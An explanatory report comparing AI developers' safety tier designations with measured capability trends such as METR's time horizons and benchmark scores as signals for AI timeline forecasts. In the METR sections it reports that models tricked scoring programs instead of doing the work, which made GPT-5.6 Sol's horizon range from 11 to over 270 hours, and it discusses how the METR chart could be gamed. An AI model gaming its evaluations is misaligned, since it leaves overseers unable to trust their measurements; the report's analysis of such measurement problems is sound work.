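# Safety tier activations and measured capability trends as signposts for AI timelines

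## What a safety tier and a capability trend each report

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety policies, many of which define levels of risk, called safety tiers, in advance. When a company judges that a model has reached a tier, its policy requires safeguards such as tighter security around the model's weights (its learned numbers) or filters on dangerous requests. A designation is a developer's public statement that a model or the company has reached a tier, or that the developer is treating it as if it had. If the developer also puts safeguards into effect, the designation is an activation. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model.

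Other organisations measure the same models on fixed tests, and a capability trend is the line through the scores plotted against time. Forecasters often use the trend in time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

### Forecasts and signposts

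A timeline forecast assigns probabilities to the dates when AI might become able to do a particular thing. Forecasters usually quote the median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. For example, Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, gives medians of late 2025 for AI that can help novices acquire and deploy known biological weapons, late 2026 for AI that can help experts develop new ones, and early 2028 for AI that can help novices develop new ones.

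The late 2026 date was based partly on METR's trend. The post's author expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours around April 2026 and to do eight-hour tasks reliably around December. The author thought it reasonable that an AI at that level could support experts in new research, but warned that measurements from other fields are "at best very weak proxies" for skill in biology.

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that should change a forecast like this one. A useful signpost is more probable if advanced AI is near than if it is far off (the ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio), and is something the forecaster did not already expect. An eight-hour horizon in April 2026, exactly on the trend line, would hardly shift the forecast, but one in January would move the later dates forward.

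The same post also lists another kind of indicator for the expert threshold, which is AI companies reporting that their models have reached the matching tier. The author was therefore watching both signals. But the trend is usually public by the time a company reports a tier, so the remaining question is whether the designation still changes the forecast given the trend data.

### How a designation comes about

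METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen developers. It describes capability thresholds as levels of AI capability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations. The three largest developers use different names for their tiers.

- Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and upward), each a standard of security and deployment safeguards. Since its rewrite of February 2026 the policy has relied on a table of thresholds instead, and "ASL-3" survives as the name of a set of protections.
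- OpenAI has High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that open a new route without precedent. Both apply separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement.
- Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process from initial concern to announcement. The process begins with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It fully tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible at that scale with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

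Staff then write a threshold in words. A model equipped with tools reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model, having set in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it.

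The scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across OpenAI. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not the scores alone, to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it may ask for more research. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them while it is still in development, and the 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The public learns of the finding last. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasoning, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

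Other companies follow similar steps but assign them to different roles. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, internal experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" below each Critical level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model crosses the threshold, experts assess how close it is to the Critical level. If they find that it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold.

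The process ends in a decision about safeguards. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Google also accepts models beyond a Critical level once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A safety tier sets the conditions under which a company may proceed and was not designed to measure AI progress.

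Companies also act before they are sure that a model has reached a tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The designation is precautionary because OpenAI could not exclude the tier but had not shown that Astra was in it.

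When a developer can no longer rule out a capability, the model may be stronger, or the tests may have become too easy to exclude anything. The difference matters to forecasters. In February, Anthropic (2026) described something close to the second situation. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

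### How a point on a trend line comes about

To produce a trend point, an evaluator gives each model the same set of tasks. Each model attempts each task several times, because it can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The evaluator turns the share of successes into a score, which may be a plain percentage, a time horizon, or a composite of many benchmarks. METR estimates time horizons by relating success to how long the tasks take skilled people, and the research group Epoch AI publishes a composite called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The evaluator plots each score at the model's release date and fits a line through the models that led the field when they came out.

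If a quantity grows by a constant factor, the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. For a time horizon *H* at time *t*,

log₂ *H*(*t*) = *a* + *t*/*d*

where *a* is the starting level and *d* the doubling time. Forecasting AI Futures used exactly this reasoning, with a pencil's precision. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 had been about four months. Eight hours is 3.5 times as long, or 1.8 doublings. The author rounded this to two, which made eight months and gave April 2026. The horizon for 80% success had historically been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching eight hours at that reliability would take two more doublings, and the date moved to December.

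A fitted capability trend gives a forecaster a level and a speed, while a safety tier designation gives neither directly. A change in speed can be the more important finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on such a change. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about that assessment, Rodriguez describes a plot of Anthropic's test scores for its models whose slope roughly doubles around October 2025.

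But a capability trend does not measure harm. An eight-hour horizon on software tasks does not show whether a novice could make a pathogen, so a forecaster has to assume a link between the two, as the biology forecast does. A threshold such as OpenAI's for biology at least refers to the dangerous ability itself.

### Four criteria

Timeliness is the delay between a capability existing inside a company and the public signal of it. Outsiders seldom know when the capability first existed, so the earliest internal use that the company later disclosed has to stand in for that date. Company policies leave room for long delays. Google runs its full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, which may come well after staff have begun to use the model. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already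 analysed in public, but the 30 days start when the company determines that it has such a model, not when the model first exists.

Trend lines that include only released models have the same limitation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models' scores make that reading untenable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the companies, so outsiders find it difficult to get a strong sense of the pace.

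The delay can also be negative. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Such a designation is a forecast, and other forecasters have to decide how much they trust the people who made it.

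Manipulability is how far the issuer or the tested party can move the signal without changing the capability. It does not imply bad faith. The issuer of a designation has many ways to move it, because it writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and weighs the evidence. Some of these changes are visible. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company records the changes; version 3.3, for example, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the top tier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, though OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of tightening its standards.

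A change in a company's judgment is harder to see than a change to a written threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic's policy replaced fixed levels with a call for strong arguments that risk is low, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. Anthropic's answer is partly procedural. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and outside reviewers must examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers models beyond the AI research threshold. These are real constraints, but they apply after the company has done its reasoning.

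A developer has less control over a capability trend than over a safety tier, because someone else chooses the tasks and computes the score. It can still train on similar problems, submit a model in its most favourable configuration or hold a model back. It can also limit what an evaluator publishes from internal data. Anthropic gave METR such data but kept the right to redact whatever was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk, so the redactions did not change the finding, but they made it much harder for anyone else to check.

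A signpost is publicly legible if lay readers draw the right conclusion from it. A safety tier has a short name, and "Critical" suggests the intended meaning, but the definition behind the name is harder to convey. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The first of those conditions is a far lower bar than the framework's own, which requires working exploits of every severity across many critical systems. The article also listed persuasion among the framework's risk areas, sixteen months after OpenAI had removed it.

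Safety tiers confuse experienced readers too. Months after Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections, Forecasting AI Futures quoted odds of 37% that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. The odds may have been sensible given the exact wording of the question, since Anthropic had said only that it could not clearly rule out that level. Few people outside the field would distinguish between activating the protections and announcing that a system is at that level.

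Trend figures are also easy to misread. An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, not to how long the machine works. Rodriguez, whose job is to explain such things, admitted that she found "twice as fast" hard to grasp.

Resolution is the smallest difference in capability that a signal can show. OpenAI's scheme has three states in each risk area (below High, High and Critical), so a model can improve a great deal without changing designation, and two models with the same designation may differ widely. The test results that a company publishes alongside a designation can be much more detailed, but a forecaster could use them without the designation.

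A capability trend can in principle reflect any improvement, but in practice it is limited by noise and saturation. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Even with access to Anthropic's internal scores, METR could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times, a range that includes both a modest gain and the doubling Anthropic had set as its own threshold.

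## METR's time horizons, 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon and reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters quote this capability trend more often than any other. METR has since replaced part of its test suite, corrected an error in its calculations and, in November 2026, added much longer tasks. These revisions have changed some models' estimated horizons by half.

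### From test runs to a horizon

A task consists of written instructions, a place to submit the result, and a program that checks whether the result is correct. Typical tasks are writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the task as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their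 product), which limits the effect of one very slow worker. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few successes or no valid timing, so it used an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. METR launches six independent runs of every test task, or more than 1,000 runs per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new values. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

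The results go into a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. If *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, then

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The quantity *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A larger *α* means a stronger model, and *β* sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At *p* = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. At 80% the odds are 4, whose logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (*α* − 1.39)/*β*.

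Suppose an invented model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each.

| Human time | Runs | Successes | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 54 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 45 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 60 | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 60 | 15 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each fourfold increase in task length cuts the odds of success to a third, which gives *β* = 0.549 and *α* = 4.34. The 50% horizon is four hours, as the table suggests, and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth as long. METR's 2025 paper found roughly the same ratio in real models.

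METR's trend line runs through the horizons of successive leading models. If a new model has a horizon of four hours, and the best earlier model came out six months before with a horizon of one hour, the horizon has doubled twice in six months, so the doubling time is three months. METR doesn't use release dates when fitting the curves that give each model's horizon, so the method doesn't force the points into a line.

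The example also shows how much a few long tasks can change the estimates. If the model solved two of the 16-hour tasks that it always failed before, in all six runs of each, successes at that length would rise from 15 to 27. The fitted horizon would rise from four hours to a little over seven, and the doubling time would fall from three months to about two.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon as METR then measured it, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

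### The series and its revisions, to June 2026

For most of 2025, METR tested new models on its original suite of 170 tasks, and their time horizons stayed near the trend of doubling every seven months. But the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 14 of the 170 took people eight hours or more, and for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was more than four times the estimate.

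In January 2026 METR replaced the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the old version was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the others. It also moved to different testing software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The results below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

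| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On METR's new task suite, time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. METR attributed most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one, and since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109. The doubling time for the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to carry over the old values for the earliest models.

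So the same release supports growth of about 3.6, 7 or 17 times a year, depending on whether the line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written in response, settled on ten times a year and treated that rate as a sign of short timelines, with a median of three years to human-level AI. It also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and could no longer raise it so quickly. The choice of starting year therefore affects such a forecast more than any single new model does.

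On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted slopes away from extreme values. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An April news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. Forecasting AI Futures had expected the frontier to pass eight hours around April, so the model was ahead of that forecast even on the corrected figures.

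By then the new suite, too, was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and calls for much longer ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added no more points before November.

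In June METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR calculated all three from the same runs, but applied different rules to runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. The difference is very large because there are so few long tasks, just as two extra tasks nearly doubled the horizon in the invented example. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

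### The update of 20 November 2026

In November 2026, METR responded to the ceiling with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on an extended set of tasks. These tests covered public models, whereas the assessment METR had published two weeks earlier was done from inside Anthropic.

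MIT Technology Review reported on the update the same day. Newsroom America's summary of that article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

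A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means that horizons grow about tenfold a year. It is longer than January's figure of 89 days and shorter than the 2025 figure of seven months, but all three come from different tasks and different sets of models. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and OpenAI began to release Astra 210 days later, on 3 September. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about four months per doubling over that period. This fits the new value well enough, given how loose "about a working week" is.

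The open-ended tasks gave a different result. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The open-ended tasks matter for forecasts because the horizon is measured on work that a program can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on similar problems, especially in coding and mathematics, where a computer can confirm a correct answer immediately. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so it provides much less to train on. If progress on checkable work carries over to such choices, the 3.6-month trend is very useful for predicting when AI will be able to do research by itself. If it does not, the trend could continue for years while people still do the most important part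 of research. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tests and said that the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

But the tests measure these skills at only one point in time, so they can't show a trend. Models that fail today might be improving quickly, and METR will need to repeat the tasks on later models to find out.

### Objections to the series

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph*, published in January 2026, objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of this. Its 2025 paper reported much lower performance on "messier" tasks, and in later work METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. According to the April news summary, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, another coding test, because of their quality and style.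 METR also thinks its human completion times are too long, because its contractors start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire, and an employee who knows the code would finish sooner.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares data that AI companies published on their own staff's work with horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, Naam finds a task length of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

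METR never claimed that its horizons would transfer to other work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is well within that range. The gap equals about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace, so a forecaster who trusts the slope could move the predicted date later by that much. Naam makes the stronger claim that this correction would not be enough because the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

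OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which means that the task length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Slow growth in the 80% time horizon is compatible with this if the agents have improved on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but in only 25% of attempts to write code for serving models.

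Epoch AI's staff ran a similar comparison with tasks from their own jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the staff would expect of an employee.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's formula rather than its tasks. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. When they instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

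Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than their baseline, a variant of METR's formula, did. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new values fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this problem probably does not affect the November figures.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good index of ability even where its numbers are wrong about task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks need not follow the same relationship, and that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond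 the range tested so far. METR's new tasks extend well beyond that range, so November's horizon of a working week may not be a simple continuation of February's 12 hours.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis, uses more than 65,000 of METR's runs to study how likely an agent is to go wrong during each further stretch of work. A time-horizon curve cannot show this. Success may fall with task length because the agent risks a fatal error every hour, or because more of the long tasks are beyond it. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the fall in success therefore seems to come from tasks that are beyond the agent, and six runs of a task contain much less information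 than six separate tasks would.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reaches a similar judgment after applying METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The method described the data robustly but did not explain why models fail. A formula based on a different assumption about failure ranked the models in nearly the same order and produced horizons of similar size.

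Several results suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found a much longer doubling time of about a year. That trend held when the researchers removed any one model or benchmark, although the individual horizons were noisy. METR's January revision fits this pattern only in part. It raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged, but it shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and forecasters extrapolate from the recent trend.

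### The series on the four criteria

METR keeps a dated log of additions to its chart, so it is easy to calculate how long after a model's release METR added its horizon.

| Model | Release | On METR's chart | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
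| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
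| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

For the first four models, the figure came out within a day of release. For the other eight, the median delay was about 34 days. A measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. METR publishes only once a model is public, even if it measured the model earlier.

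METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and explains that its capacity is limited and that it tends to prioritize evaluations that inform risk assessments. METR added no new point to its chart for 196 days, from 8 May to 20 November. At the pace METR then reported, the frontier horizon would have doubled almost twice in that time. Astra had been on the market for 78 days when the November update appeared.

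**Manipulability.** Developers train their models on the kinds of work that METR tests. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then determined frontier models' scores, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy similar problems for training, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's measured horizon. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this, but suggests that companies target these skills for commercial reasons, with the same effect on the chart.

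METR has some protection against this. It keeps its tasks private and tests open models only on hosts that store none of the data. It also checks for cheating by hand, though the result can then depend heavily on METR's scoring rule, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's revisions can also change the numbers without any change in the models, as they did in January and March. But METR announces its revisions and publishes its code and the results of individual runs, so Nguyen and Fithian could refit the whole series without its permission. Outsiders can't recheck the judgment behind a company's designation in the same way.

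People often misread METR's famous time-horizon chart. METR answers the most common questions on its web page, where it explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. Reports of the doubling time are also unreliable. The April news summary put seven months in its headline, although METR had reported much faster recent growth in January. In November both Newsroom America and Faisal wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when the figure in the 2025 paper was seven. A forecaster who relies on press coverage for the doubling time could be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

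METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That is about two doublings, which take a little over seven months at the November rate. The width of the interval overstates the difficulty of comparing models, because METR calculates it by resampling the tasks as well as the runs, and the choice of tasks affects models that attempt the same ones in similar ways.

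This advantage shrinks once models solve nearly every task. When Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Other evidence was clearer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, mentions agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, though imperfectly, which would have taken a person weeks or months. The author doubted that METR could build enough new software tasks to measure the models through the end of the year.

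METR extended the suite, but for half a year the chart showed little more than that the best models had passed about eight hours. Mythos Preview's interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the November rate. The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol span at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months at the same rate.

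## Benchmark scores and combined indices

METR's suite ran short of hard tasks within months of its renewal, and most AI tests also run out of hard problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, someone writes a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a newsletter essay from 2025, points out that forecasters therefore cannot draw a long-term trend line. At the time, nobody could predict benchmark scores for the models of 2027, because tests hard enough for them did not exist.

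### Single benchmarks

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one problem. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

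The first and last scores on this line come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as wrong, so the early scores may have been a little low, but that cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points. The tier was useful to forecasters for only fourteen months.

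ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the equivalent of METR's scaffold. The lower score is from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher score is from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory during a long run.

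OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses Astra's 62.7% score to compare it with other models, and a forecaster measuring the speed of progress should do the same. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do with the best available software has good reason to prefer its 99.9% score. The two scores differ by 37 points, more than the 32.5 points between Opus 5 and Astra on the comparable measure.

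SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real open-source software. The model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) treats this reversal as the most visible case of an old problem. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the total) that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

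Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be solved without having seen the answer, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that has memorized the original programmers' fixes might still pass some of these tasks, because the tests accept those fixes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memorization of the answers.

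In July 2026 OpenAI audited a second coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, using AI agents under human supervision and a separate group of human reviewers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI says it relies on accurate measurement for safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, and that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Errors in the kind of tests that produce the trend lines can therefore also affect safety tier designations.

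OpenAI also competes on these leaderboards, and a company has little reason to look for faults in a test that it is winning. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch has started reviewing benchmarks itself. Its October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reported eight new reviews. One found the benchmark sound, three found it flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

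### How Epoch's index joins the tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to draw the long line that single benchmarks cannot supply. It combines 41 of them into one score per model. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If *s* is the model's score as a share of the maximum, then

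log [*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *α*(*C* − *D*)

with natural logarithms. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits, except that METR takes a task's difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI models do on it.

Take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1. The older has a difficulty of 130 and the newer a difficulty of 160.

| Model's capability | Score on the older test | Score on the newer test |
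|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |
| 180 | 99% | 88% |

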